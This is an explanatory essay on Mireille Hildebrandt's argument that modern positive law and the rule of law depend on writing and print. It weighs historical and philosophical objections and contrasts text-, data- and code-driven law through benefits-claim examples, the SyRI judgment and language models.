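# Mireille Hildebrandt on how modern law depends on text and the printing press

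## What Hildebrandt claims about law, text and print

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that modern positive law and the rule of law are affordances of human language, script and the printing press, so neither can be taken for granted under another information infrastructure. An affordance is, roughly, something that an environment makes possible without causing it. Positive law is law made by a competent authority, such as a statute, a judgment or a binding administrative decision. Under the rule of law, the law binds the government as well as its subjects, and independent courts make the final decision on what the law means. An information infrastructure is the dominant means by which a society stores and passes on information, whether speech, handwriting, print or computing.

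Hildebrandt held chairs at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where she taught law to computer science students. From 2019 until 1 January 2024 she led COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), a project of lawyers and computer scientists funded by an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. According to CORDIS, the European Union's register of the research it funds, the project's core thesis is that once legal practice takes up computational law (law that runs on machine learning or computer code), the way law exists could change, and individuals could find it harder to obtain a remedy. In a Radboud University interview, *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, Hildebrandt recalls that the project arose when people had begun to see software that predicts judgments as an answer to court backlogs,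 which at the European Court of Human Rights had at one point reached 16,000 cases.

### Affordance

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of COHUBICOL's study of computational law, McBride gives the examples of a chair, which affords sitting, and a stair, which affords climbing. An affordance is a relation between the object and its user, so the same stair affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn. It makes an action possible but does not make anyone take it.

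Gibson was thinking mostly of material surroundings, but Hildebrandt extends his concept to institutions. Print affords a certain kind of law, which becomes part of people's surroundings and affords them other things, above all protection. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions* marks the difference with prepositions: law is an affordance *of* text, and legal protection is what law affords *for* human beings. The justification for extending the concept is that institutions depend on material things. People create them by speaking and writing, which takes voices, bodies and paper, and then have to find their way among courts and contracts much as they do among walls and stairs.

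The half of the extension that concerns people is easier to accept. A person with a grievance is related to a court roughly as a climber is to a stair. With print, it is less obvious who corresponds to the climber. In *Affordance*, Hildebrandt writes of what an infrastructure affords "for the constitution of the law", but law is not an organism that climbs or sits. The claim makes better sense if it means that print enabled legislators to address strangers, lawyers to compare texts and litigants to hold officials to a published rule, and that an institution grew out of many such acts. Read this way, it is a historical claim, which is much harder to check than whether a person can climb a stair.

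### Legal effect and law's mode of existence

Hildebrandt claims that text made possible a particular way of producing legal effect, that is, the change in status, rights or duties that law attaches to an act or event. She explains legal effect through the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of speech acts, utterances that do something instead of reporting it. As Hildebrandt (2020) points out in *Code-Driven Law*, the words "I declare you husband and wife" create a marriage rather than describe one. The legal effect of a sale is likewise to create two obligations, one to deliver the goods and one to pay the price. These obligations are distinct from the delivery and payment themselves, so a buyer who never pays still owes the money.

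Legal effect therefore differs from both physical force and logical deduction. Hildebrandt (2008) gives two examples in *Legal and Technological Normativity*. A driver who breaks the speed limit has still driven the car, but a couple who skip the registration that the law requires for marriage are not married. She adds that an oral culture may mark a marriage with bracelets or a spot on the forehead, where a written culture keeps a civil register. Institutions such as marriage can thus exist without writing, so her thesis that modern law depends on text must concern something more specific than the power of words to bind.

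Hildebrandt calls this law's mode of existence. In *Modes of Existence*, she says the term means "nothing more than the way that law exists", which differs from the way a table, a religion or an economy exists. She took the term from the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, who had taken it from the philosopher Étienne Souriau. On Latour's view, science, religion and law each have their own way of settling what counts as true, and none can settle it for the others. Hildebrandt gives the example of a raised thumb. A biologist can describe everything that happens in the hand, but in a society where the gesture concludes a contract, it takes someone who knows the law to say that a contract has been made. Law itself sets the conditions under which an utterance has legal effect.

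Up to this point Hildebrandt follows Latour, but she disagrees with him about the importance of law's material medium. McBride cites the anthropologist Alain Pottage, who complains that Latour often treats law as nothing more than a process of enunciation. Writing is present in Latour's account, but in a supporting role. Hildebrandt holds that law's mode of existence depends partly on its medium, so a change of medium may change the mode. She says that law may be on the verge of such a change, and that Latour would perhaps not agree. As a lawyer, she declares her loyalty to modes of existence that are compatible with the rule of law.

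Much of Hildebrandt's argument depends on this disagreement. If law alone decides what counts as law, a legislature could presumably make a program's output a valid legal decision, and law would continue much as before. Hildebrandt needs the claim that modern law depends on text and print to explain why doing so might change more than the legislature intended.

### Rule by law and rule of law

Government uses law as an instrument under both rule by law and the rule of law. Under rule by law, it enforces its own reading of the law, while under the rule of law someone else has the final say on what the law means. In the 2020 chapter, Hildebrandt ties this contrast to Montesquieu, who put the court in the king's place in the absolutist maxim that the king speaks the law. A system with judges is still rule by law if the magistrate who settles the dispute belongs to the administration.

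Hildebrandt (2016), in *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, compares the division between government and courts to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. A government has reason to legislate carefully if it knows that an independent court will interpret its enactments and apply them to the government too. Because the court is also part of the state, citizens resist the state's authority by appealing to that same authority. The 2008 article calls this the paradox of the *Rechtsstaat*, the German counterpart of the rule of law.

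In Hildebrandt's account, print initially supported rule by law rather than the rule of law. In 2008 she credits script and the printing press with part of the success of rule by law, because they carried a ruler's commands further in space and time. In her 2016 lecture, rule by law again comes first, and the independent court later turns it into the rule of law. Print was compatible with both, so print alone cannot explain the change. COHUBICOL accepts this, and holds that the rule of law also needs institutions that keep one another in check.

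The COHUBICOL project holds that norms which nobody can contest in court are not legal norms but "discipline, management or administration". It presents this as a normative position, and not everyone shares it. For the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin (a different Austin), law was the general command of a sovereign. If the thesis relied on this definition alone, a computer system whose decisions nobody could challenge would be excluded from law by definition, leaving nothing to show about print or computing. The thesis has content only if it concerns whether a person can, in practice, still bring an interpretation or decision before someone with the power to change it.

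### From 2008 to 2023

In her 2008 article, Hildebrandt wrote about sensors and "Ambient Intelligence", a vision of homes and cars that adapt to their users unasked. She wanted one concept that would cover both these devices and statutes. She chose "normativity", by which she meant the way a rule or a technology induces, inhibits or rules out behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it to and whether or not it is morally good. A statute can forbid a tired person to drive, while a car that detects fatigue can cut the engine. The comparison showed printed law to be one technology among others, with its own limits. She concluded that modern law is "not only influenced by, but rather constituted by" script and print, an idea she traced to her 2002 doctoral thesis. She still used the word "affordance" only in passing, and one endnote calls the rule of law an affordance of the modern state without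 mentioning the press.

In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), Hildebrandt turned from devices to a whole society in which machine learning systems predict people's conduct and act on the predictions. The book added the concept of mode of existence, which she tied to the printing press. In explaining what is worth preserving, she follows the German jurist Gustav Radbruch. She holds that law serves justice, legal certainty and the purposes of policy, that these aims often conflict in particular cases, and that law should sustain the tension while still reaching a judgment. *Law As an Affordance* (2016), her reply to five reviewers of the book, restates her thesis that a computational environment might not afford a rule of law under which people can test and contest decisions.

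The 2016 lecture put the claim in the form given at the head of this section, with a footnote saying that affording is not causing. It also added a comparison with information theory. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, published in 1948, measures information without regard to meaning, so that engineers can remove redundant signs from a message and send the rest faster. Hildebrandt argues that legal sources need some redundancy, because an excess of information leaves room for several interpretations and lets meanings shift as circumstances do. The parallel is looser than it looks, because Shannon's redundancy lies in the signs, as she observes, while hers lies in what they mean. The lecture also made a distinction that does not depend on Shannon, between informing people about the consequences of their acts and bringing those consequences about. Law does both, whereas a database of judgments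 can inform people but has no authority to bring about a consequence such as a marriage.

By 2020 Hildebrandt was writing about law written in computer code. She argued that code merges the enactment, interpretation and application of a rule into one step, while written law leaves a distance between legislator, administration and court. *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* (2023) returns to law that people make and apply by interpreting written sources. In it, she says that text is to lawyers what water is to fish. She argues that even unwritten law, such as custom, depends on written law, because a society without script has no "unwritten" law, only an oral order of a different sort. She calls the principles of the rule of law "not merely historical artifacts but also technological artifacts". She also concedes that nobody could take legal protection for granted in the age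 of text either.

Hildebrandt's wording softened between 2008 and 2023. In 2008 she described script and print as "preconditions" that "constituted" modern law, but in 2023 she wrote that print "merely afforded" the rule of law. The earlier wording implies that modern law could not have arisen without script and print, while the later wording leaves open that the rule of law could have arisen in other ways. Hildebrandt does not say that she has withdrawn the stronger claim, and phrases she used after 2008, such as "deeply dependent", still allow for it.

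### Three claims that need separating

That law uses text is plain enough. Legislators publish statutes and judges write judgments, and nobody on either side of the argument doubts it.

Hildebrandt claims that text made certain legal institutions possible, including independent courts with the final say. Since this is a claim about the past, one would expect it to rest on evidence of how writing and print changed the work of rulers, lawyers and judges. But McBride quotes her as saying that her account is neither merely historiography nor social-scientific research into what caused modern law and the modern state. This makes it unclear what would count against the claim. A society with such courts but no printing press would refute the "precondition" version but not the "affordance" version.

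The historical claim does not imply that those institutions would weaken without text. Text may have been needed only to build them, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until the keystone is in, or they may still depend on it. Hildebrandt does not expect writing to vanish, and for her "without text" means that people's reading of written sources no longer settles what the law requires. COHUBICOL's *Goals* describes the study of the consequences of such a change as speculation and argumentation from the assumptions built into each technology, and says that this study does not call for empirical research.

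Hildebrandt's practical conclusion is that protection will take deliberate work, which she calls legal protection by design: building the means of challenging a system, and checks on those who run it, into its technical design. This conclusion requires less than the conditional claim does, and the weaker, "affordance" version is enough to support it. If text made certain protections possible, anyone replacing it should check how those protections will be provided, even if another technology could provide them. To show that the rule of law could not survive the change, Hildebrandt would need the stronger version, or an independent reason to think that code and statistics cannot do what text did. The following sections examine the claims about what text made possible and what would weaken without it.

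## How writing and print are said to open law to interpretation and challenge

Hildebrandt developed her account of how text made law contestable piece by piece between 2008 and 2023. Together, the pieces form an argument in six steps.

1. In face-to-face speech, the speaker can correct a listener's misunderstanding.
2. Writing separates a text from its author, so readers have to interpret it without the author's help.
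3. Print puts identical copies before many distant readers, which increases both the need for interpretation and the need to put the law in systematic order.
4. Natural language allows several defensible readings, so people can challenge any one of them.
5. Disputes over meaning therefore need closure: somebody has to decide, and give reasons.
6. When an independent court provides the closure, and the government has to accept it, rule by law becomes the rule of law. This step is institutional, because text alone does not supply the court.

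### A leaking roof

Suppose a rule requires landlords to mend a leaking roof "within a reasonable time". In a village without writing, an elder might announce the rule. If a landlord takes it to mean sometime this year, the elder can say at once that it means before the rains.

Once a legislature has written the rule down, the landlord reads it without the legislature there to explain it. Hildebrandt follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that writing frees a text from its author's control. While a speaker can point at the roof in question, Hildebrandt notes in her 2008 article that a writer cannot point and so is never sure how readers will understand the words. COHUBICOL adds that a statute's author "dies" at each election, when a new legislature takes office. Readers are still not free to choose any meaning, because a text that could mean anything would be meaningless.

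Authors are often absent from oral law too, however. If the rule about roofs came from the elder's great-grandfather, nobody can ask him what he meant. Oral law differs from written law in having no wording that stays the same while people argue about it. Hildebrandt's argument in the 2016 lecture fits this difference better and is a firmer basis for her case than the author's absence. She argues that writing places a norm outside the people it binds, so they can look at it and object, whereas people who follow a rule out of unnoticed habit have nothing in front of them to dispute.

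Print puts the same sentence before thousands of landlords and tenants. It increases the number of readers and thereby of readings, according to Duarte in *The texture of text-driven normativity*, a title that several chapters of the COHUBICOL study share. Hildebrandt's chapter of the same title describes a second effect. Norms that reach further in time and space multiply and start to collide, so lawyers have to read each one in the light of the others. If a statute on building contracts also contains the words "reasonable time", a lawyer will ask whether they mean the same there. The two effects partly offset each other, because a systematic order rules out some of the readings that more readers produce.

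Suppose a rule requires landlords to make repairs within a reasonable time, and a roof leaks. The tenant says two weeks is reasonable because water is coming in, and the landlord says eight because every roofer in town is busy. Both can defend their reading of "reasonable". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", and Hildebrandt cites him for it but goes further. For Hart, a general word has a core of settled meaning and doubt arises at its edges, so a landlord who waits three years has broken the rule on anybody's reading. Hildebrandt holds that deciding what the law means always takes interpretation, even when nobody notices it. Hart's more modest view is enough to explain why the tenant and the landlord can argue, but only Hildebrandt's supports the claim that people can challenge any reading.

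Hildebrandt accepts that speech is as open-textured as writing, but says that text reinforces the consequences of the ambiguity already present in language. Van den Hoven writes in *The texture of text-driven normativity* that this ambiguity may have been "a happy accident" for legal protection, and is arguably law's most important feature. But it can also harm the tenant, because a landlord who answers to nobody will read a vague word like "reasonable" to suit himself. Ambiguity lets people argue for a different reading, but it protects them only if someone is obliged to hear the argument.

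Suppose a court orders the repair within three weeks. Hildebrandt says the judges must justify that decision from the law in force and in view of the arguments on both sides. A judge's bad temper might explain a ruling, but it cannot justify one. Duarte adds that the parties argue for the outcome they want, while the judge has to answer for the legal system as a whole. Once written down, the judgment becomes another text for others to interpret, and a landlord in a later case can argue that his leak is smaller. Closure therefore ends the current dispute but doesn't permanently fix the meaning of the word. Hildebrandt calls this combination the "double play of contestability and predictability" and considers it central to the rule of law.

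Finally, the landlord might be the state's own housing ministry. If ministry officials decide how long the ministry may reasonably take, the tenant still lives under rule by law, even with a printed statute, a good argument and perhaps a reasoned reply. Changing that requires a court outside the ministry's control. The earlier steps give a government reason to have somebody settle disputes, but no reason to choose somebody who might rule against it. Hildebrandt therefore claims too much when she writes, in one sentence of her 2023 chapter, that the nature of text "leads a shift" from rule by law to the rule of law.

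### Delay

Hildebrandt also ties interpretation to time. In 2016 she argued that modern law builds on the "linearity and sequential processing demands of written text", which call for interpretation, reflection and contestation. In 2008 she traced a "pervasive sense of delay" in written law to the distance between author and public, and to the labour of keeping a growing body of rules coherent. In *Law at a Crossroads* (2010), she described the "delays and hesitations" that come before a court applies the law. She regards the need for reflection as a precondition of critical reasoning and of a fair trial.

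In the roof example, years may pass between when the statute is enacted and the first dispute about it. The tenant then writes a letter, the landlord answers, and there is a hearing and possibly an appeal. At each point somebody can object before a bailiff enforces anything.

Sequential reading explains little of this, since speech also arrives one word after another. A listener cannot slow speech down, but a written text stays in place, so the reader can reflect on it by stopping, going back and comparing two clauses. The time between enactment and enforcement comes largely from procedure, such as notice periods, hearings and appeals that suspend an order. Text allows delay, but only procedural rules can guarantee it, since a government can print a decree in the morning and enforce it by noon. Delay also harms some people, such as a tenant waiting for a leaking roof to be repaired.

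### Why "unwritten" law is said to need writing

Hildebrandt's claim that even unwritten law presupposes writing is partly about words. Nobody would have called law "unwritten" before writing existed, just as nobody called a guitar acoustic before there were electric ones. If the claim were only about words, it would imply little about law.

She also means that writing changes speech. Once people can check a statement against a text, they speak, remember and argue with the text in mind. She cites two books for the idea that text is a technology. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong argued that people in oral cultures rely on formula and repetition to preserve what they know, and that writing frees them for more abstract analysis. In *The Logic of Writing and the Organization of Society* (1986), the anthropologist Jack Goody examined the effects of writing on religion,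 the economy, the state and law. English common law fits her claim well, because lawyers looked for it in written reports of cases even though they long described it as unwritten.

Norms can also be contested in oral societies, as when a villager disputes a custom before the elders, though the villager has no fixed wording to hold them to. Writing even removes one kind of challenge. In *Law Without Matter?*, the sociologist of law Michał Dudek (2023) observes that someone who hears a rule from another person can ask for the reasons behind it or try to bargain over it, and loses that chance when the rule is on paper. Hildebrandt's argument about script does not settle how much protection people had in oral societies.

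### What the history of print supports

Hildebrandt relies on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein for her account of the press's effects. Eisenstein argued that print transformed European learning by spreading, standardising and preserving texts, so that scholars in different cities could consult the same page. Adrian Johns disputed part of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that print did not fix texts by itself. Early printed copies varied, printers pirated one another's books, and readers had to work out whom to trust. Johns credited reliable editions to printers, booksellers and the authorities who policed them.

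Johns's objection counts against the causal claim that the press itself produced identical texts. It counts less against the claim that the press afforded them, since he does not deny that printers could produce uniform copies when people took the trouble. But it changes the third step of the argument. The tenant and the landlord can rely on having the same statute because another institution vouches for the official edition.

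*The Commoning of the Common Law* (Ross, 1998) studies a debate over printing English law that ran from 1520 to 1640. One risk common lawyers saw was that people outside the profession would get hold of legal materials. They evidently expected print to bring law new readers, as Hildebrandt's argument requires, but whether it did depended partly on what lawyers and printers chose to publish.

Harold Berman's *Law and Revolution* (1983) poses a problem for the argument about print, because it dates the origin of the Western legal tradition to the late eleventh and twelfth centuries. In that period the church built up a hierarchy of courts, and universities began to train professional lawyers. Around 1140, some three centuries before Gutenberg's press, Gratian, a teacher of church law at Bologna, set out to reconcile the church's contradictory rules in one systematic work. Berman also traced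 the idea that law binds rulers to this period, when church and secular courts competed for jurisdiction.

If Berman is right, print was not a precondition of systematic law or professional courts, and any version of Hildebrandt's thesis that treats it as one is false. The claim that law depends on writing is unaffected, because Gratian worked from manuscripts and produced one himself. Her 2010 chapter is compatible with this, since it says that print extended distances "already inherent in the script". Print would then have changed law in degree, by adding copies, readers and disputes about meaning to a kind of law that handwriting had already made possible.

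China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is the opposite case, with print but no independent courts, since the county magistrate who heard cases was also the emperor's local administrator. In *Circulating the Code* (2020), Ting Zhang shows that commercial publishers sold the imperial legal code, with commentaries and precedents, to anyone who could afford it. Zhang connects this trade with the rise of unofficial legal experts, a population well informed about the law and a high rate of litigation. Much of what Hildebrandt's argument predicts therefore happened without independent courts, as people read the law, commented on it and took their disputes to the magistrate.

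The Qing evidence refutes the claim that print is sufficient for the rule of law, but not the claim of affordance, that print makes it possible. Qing publishers mostly printed from carved woodblocks, whereas Hildebrandt writes about the printing press, but this probably makes little difference to someone reading a copy of the code. The case supports her on the early steps and confirms that the last one needs a separate explanation.

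The books by Johns, Berman and Zhang address their own historical questions and do not reply to Hildebrandt. Neither does Richard Ross's review essay *Communications Revolutions and Legal Culture: An Elusive Relationship* (2002). Ross reviews work by Ethan Katsh and by Ronald Collins and David Skover, who predicted that electronic media would reshape legal culture. They wrote in the tradition of Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist who held that a medium matters more than what it carries. Ross contrasts them with scholars outside law who find that a medium's effects vary with its setting. He recommends comparing legal systems that are mostly alike but differ in their means of communication.

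Comparing two similar legal systems, one with print and one without, would test a causal claim directly. It could also weaken the lesser claim about what print affords. If litigants in both systems had much the same chances to challenge the law, then print afforded little that manuscript did not. Hildebrandt's later work makes such a test harder to design, because she no longer credits print alone. In a 2021 lecture that Duarte cites and COHUBICOL presents in *Hildebrandt on Text-Driven Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, she treats modern democracy and the rule of law as affordances of map-making as well. A state needs to know where its jurisdiction ends, and a map can show it.

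### Whether law needs documents at all

The argument's premise is that law depends on its medium, but several legal philosophers deny this. Many of them treat law as an immaterial artefact, something people make that has no physical form. Luka Burazin has written that a legal system would still exist if all its original texts were destroyed. Amie Thomasson argues that a statute passed by Congress is not the same thing as the paper the president signs, and may outlast it. Kenneth Ehrenberg imagines the Belgians waking up with no memory of their legal system and believing that Belgium is a province of Luxembourg. If the Luxembourgers and everyone else went along with this, there would be no Belgian system left to dismantle. On this view, law consists of shared beliefs and meanings, and moving it from paper to another medium would matter little.

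Dudek calls this the Immateriality Thesis and makes three objections to it. One is that its supporters treat a message's content as separate from its carrier, when the two can be separated only in thought. No content exists without a carrier, and the carrier affects the message. For example, "I love you" in a text message differs from the same words spoken over dinner.

Another objection is that modern law is too large for anyone to remember. If every legal document vanished, the law could survive only in people's heads, so either people would need superhuman memories or the law would have to shrink to what an oral society can retain. Dudek credits writing with much else that lawyers take for granted, including the separation of law from morals and religion, and law's systematic order and stability. He cites a single work for most of these historical claims, so they are less secure than the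 point about memory.

Finally, Dudek objects that the thesis fits badly with the common view that law must be effective to exist. People can follow a rule only if it has reached them, and in a large society that requires material carriers.

Thomasson's example still holds, because burning one copy of a statute does not repeal it. But it shows only that a law is not identical with a particular piece of paper, not that law could exist without any carrier. Burazin has since moved closer to Dudek's view, writing that a legal system would cease to exist if all copies of its documents were destroyed and nobody remembered its norms.

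Dudek has the stronger argument on the narrow issue. Hildebrandt can use his conclusion that law depends on material carriers, but it only partly supports her argument, because he counts electronic text among those carriers. A statute on a screen can be as durable and as public as one on paper. The tenant's ability to dispute what the statute requires depends on whether people still settle that question by reading it.

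## Law applied through text, through data and through code

Hildebrandt calls law text-driven when people apply it by reading written sources. Law is data-driven when someone uses statistical patterns in past data to predict or support a legal decision, for example to forecast how a court will rule. In the 2020 chapter, Hildebrandt defines code-driven law as legal norms or policies that a contracting party, a public authority or a legislature has expressed in computer code. The code may carry out a decision itself, for example by stopping a payment, or only advise a civil servant.

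Text, data and code each have their own normativity, or way of shaping behaviour. Hildebrandt likens normativity to grammar, which speakers follow without thinking of it as a moral duty. Legal text shapes behaviour through what people, and eventually a court, take it to mean. Code fixes in advance what happens for a given input. A statistical prediction shapes behaviour when people rely on it or adjust their conduct to it.

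Data and code often work together. Hildebrandt imagines a car that detects a tired or reckless driver, and an insurance contract, written in code, that then raises the driver's premium. A statistical model scores the driver, and the code sets the threshold and the consequence. A score can also be used without code that automatically imposes a consequence. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, but the judge remains responsible for the decision on detention or parole. Hildebrandt worries that the apparent objectivity of a computed score may sway the judge.

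### A missed appointment

Suppose a statute stops benefits if a claimant misses an appointment "without good reason". One claimant misses hers because she is waiting for an ambulance with a neighbour who has collapsed.

If people apply the rule as text, an official reads her letter and decides whether helping in an emergency was a good reason. If the official says no, she can argue before a tribunal that it was, even if nobody has ever made that argument before. The tribunal decides what the words mean in her case, after the event and after hearing her.

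A programmer cannot leave the statute's phrase "good reason" as it stands, so the benefits department lists what counts: illness with a doctor's certificate, a bereavement, a job interview or a court summons. The online form offers only these four reasons. A claimant whose reason is her neighbour's illness cannot truthfully choose any of them, and the program stops her payments overnight. The people who wrote the list interpreted the statute months before her neighbour fell ill, and within the system she can dispute only whether one of the four reasons applies. Hildebrandt asks what happens to people who must describe their situation in terms they do not recognise and can appeal only in terms the software can process. A court could still rule that the list misreads the statute, but the claimant would go without the money while she waited.

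Now suppose the department trains a model on 50,000 earlier decisions to estimate how likely an official would be to accept her excuse. The model uses her record of missed appointments, how quickly she reported the absence and a broad category of reason. It is harder to say who interprets the statute here. The officials who made the earlier decisions did part of the interpreting, and so did the developers who chose the variables, a choice that Hildebrandt (2023) describes as a possible "invisible form of interpretation". The model gives her a 30 per cent chance. She can show that she has missed one appointment and not three, but her argument about the neighbour gives her little basis for challenging the score, because the score does not rest on a reading of "good reason".

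The department might then add a coded rule that stops payments whenever the score is below 40 per cent. If it lowered the threshold to 25, she would keep her benefits without any change to the statute or to her circumstances. Setting the threshold means deciding how much doubt should count in a claimant's favour, which is a legal question even though it looks like a technical one.

### The constraints of code

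Hildebrandt lists three constraints that apply to code but not to natural language. Programmers must formalise a rule by putting it in the form "if this, then that", so that a machine can deduce the result. They must also disambiguate its terms, because deduction fails if the scope of a term is unclear. Finally, nobody can assume that the resulting system is complete and consistent, a constraint she connects with the work of Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing on the limits of what formal systems can prove and compute.

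The first two constraints explain what happened to "good reason". The mathematical point matters less here, since a programmer could test every combination of four tick-boxes. Such a test would confirm that the program follows the list, but the claimant is hurt by gaps in the list itself, and the test could not show whether the list covers everything the statute means by a good reason.

Hildebrandt concludes from these constraints that code folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". The department in effect does all three when it installs the program. The claim fits code that executes itself and keeps running during an appeal. Her definition of code-driven law also covers programs that only advise, but the claim fits these poorly, because an official can still read the claimant's letter and ignore the advice.

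The chapter's subtitle, *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, refers to two effects of code. Code freezes the future because the meaning of its terms is already fixed when something unforeseen happens. It scales the past because it applies what was drawn from earlier decisions, and nothing beyond them, to every new case. The department's list contains the excuses its staff had already encountered. A model trained on their decisions would repeat their habits, including any undue strictness, thousands of times.

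One objection is that a department can edit a program in an afternoon, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Hildebrandt answers that programmers would have to keep adding sub-rules and would always lag behind events, while an open term such as "good reason" already covers the neighbour's collapse. Her answer is convincing for rare and varied excuses, but less so for common ones. A claimant can also win a new reading of a statute herself by arguing for it, but she has to wait for the department to revise its code.

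Hildebrandt also expects rigid code to produce a surge of litigation, which a legislature might try to contain by restricting appeals. That would create a space for decisions outside the rule of law. She gives no figures to support this forecast.

### Prediction and justification

A model can be trained only on past cases, so machine learning has to assume that future cases will be distributed much like them. If a railway line closes and hundreds of claimants miss appointments, the old decisions contain almost no information about cases like theirs. The department can retrain the model later, but only on decisions that someone has made in the meantime.

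Predictions also change the behaviour they predict. Once claimants learn that "illness" scores well, more of them will report an illness, and the category will no longer separate strong excuses from weak ones. Hildebrandt cites the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's summary of this effect, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hildebrandt also asks whether a data set of judgments covers disputes that never reached a court. If a claimant was too tired or too poor to appeal, the refusal will look correct in the records even if it was wrong.

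Suppose the model were nevertheless right 95 per cent of the time about what a tribunal would decide. The claimant would learn that she would probably lose, but not what would justify that result. Hildebrandt distinguishes between explaining software and justifying a decision. The explanation might be that two earlier absences lowered the claimant's score, but justifying a decision against her would require showing why those absences make waiting for an ambulance a bad reason. Judges rely on the past too, but they have to answer a party who says that her case is different.

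### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court (2020) examined SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) in its judgment of 5 February that year. The Dutch government used this risk-scoring system to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked records from different public bodies and compared them with a risk model. This could produce a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. A report did not stop anyone's benefits by itself, so SyRI was used before the kind of decision the claimant in the example faced.

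The court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the interference with privacy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court. The legislation also did not require the government to notify people named in a risk report, so someone wrongly flagged might not know there was anything to dispute.

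The judges quoted advice from the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation. It said that some algorithms predict the outcome of court cases fairly accurately, but not on the merits, so they cannot give the legal grounds that each case requires. An authority that relies on such a system will struggle to give proper reasons for its decisions. This is close to Hildebrandt's distinction between explanation and justification. But the court did not find that SyRI was such a system. The government denied that SyRI was self-learning, and the court could not check. The judgment therefore does not make statistical scoring unlawful in itself.

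Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, notes that the government did not appeal, which made the ruling final. The case supports Hildebrandt's view of text, because judges applied general words from a 1950 treaty to a technology its drafters could not have foreseen. It also shows that a data-driven system can operate under a text-driven court without displacing it. But the challenge succeeded against the legislation as a whole and did not give a flagged person a way to contest a particular score.

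### Sileno's normware

The computer scientist Giovanni Sileno thinks Hildebrandt draws her distinctions too sharply. Sileno (2024) argues in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* that people can also contest data-driven and code-driven law. They can ask whether a model's training cases resemble the cases it is now applied to, and whether the labels still mean the same thing. They can ask whether a program includes all the relevant facts and rules, and whether it formalises them correctly. Sileno also thinks "text-guided law" would be a better name than "text-driven law", because text guides people who still decide what to make of it.

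Hildebrandt could reply that these questions are about the quality of a system, while the claimant wants to argue about whether her reason is good. This reply works for a statistical model but less well for code, because nobody can judge whether the department's list is correct without interpreting "good reason".

Sileno then asks whether engineers could design systems that separate what Hildebrandt says code combines. He proposes "normware", a level of design alongside hardware and software, made up of components that express norms, definitions or expectations and guide a system without fully controlling it. Unlike an ordinary program, which carries out its instructions, a "code-guided" system would weigh an instruction against other directives, some of which could override it. In the benefits example, an appeal might suspend the stop on payments, and a tribunal's ruling on emergencies might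 enter the system as a directive that outranks the list. Sileno accepts that nobody can ever be sure a formalisation is right, so he wants appeal and overruling built in from the start.

Much of this is compatible with Hildebrandt's position. She already argued in her 2020 chapter that code applied to an unforeseen case must be open to appeal on grounds such as unreasonableness, which reintroduces ambiguity. In 2023 she called for "computational counterclaims", ways to contest a system at the level of the technology itself that do not depend on the goodwill of those who build or use the software. Normware alone cannot meet that condition, because a department that installs an appeal function can also remove it. Sileno himself treats this as a question of governance, meaning who has the power to do what. His contribution is mainly conceptual, so there is no working benefits system to judge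 it by.

### Rules that leave little to argue about

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, question the picture of law that Hildebrandt and like-minded theorists compare with code. That picture comes from old fields such as contract, tort and criminal law, where people have some freedom in how they comply with a duty, such as the duty not to injure others through carelessness, and courts work out the details in later disputes. Modern states also issue large numbers of compliance rules, which prescribe conduct step by step, such as a requirement to fit a fire alarm of a certain specification. Such rules spread widely from the 1960s and 1970s. They are meant to prevent most disputes, and many translate easily into checklists and algorithms. Ződi and Bódig think legal theorists overlook this because they concentrate on courts.

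If that is right, part of what Hildebrandt fears from code had already happened in print. The objection divides the benefits rule into two parts. Whether the claimant attended at nine o'clock on Tuesday is a checklist question, so she loses little if a program records attendance. But the phrase "without good reason" is open-ended, and she loses a great deal when the department replaces it with a list.

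Hildebrandt can reply that even the checklist part needs interpretation, because in her view every rule does. The claimant may have arrived at twenty past nine, or the department may have sent the letter to her old address, and then somebody has to decide whether she "missed" the appointment. This reply upholds her principle, but such disputes are rare, so less is lost by coding these rules. Ződi and Bódig concede that where code leaves little room to break a rule, courts lose some of their influence on how the law develops. Their objection does not extend to data-driven law, because they set prediction aside.

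### Language models

Large language models do not fit neatly into the three-way division. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, classes them as data-driven because they learn statistical patterns from their training text. She argues that they can produce text that looks like legal reasoning without doing any legal reasoning. Her evidence concerns GPT-4 and earlier systems, and newer models perform far better on reasoning tasks, so this argument is now weaker. Her point about drafting still holds. A first draft influences the final advice, contract or judgment even if the lawyer knows exactly where it came from, which McBride calls an "effect on legal effect".

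Yet a language model does not need a list of permitted excuses. An official can give it the words "good reason" and the claimant's letter, and it will produce a reasoned answer even about an excuse no programmer foresaw, such as a neighbour's collapse. Hildebrandt's argument that code must fix meanings in advance therefore does not apply to a language model, though her argument about data still does, since the model learned from existing text.

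Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argue in *Generative Interpretation* for using large language models to interpret contracts. They applied the models to the actual agreements from well-known American disputes to estimate ordinary meaning in context, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. They don't want to replace judges with models, but to give a cheap and workable aid to courts and parties with limited means, who might otherwise have to rely on more expensive and arguably less certain methods.

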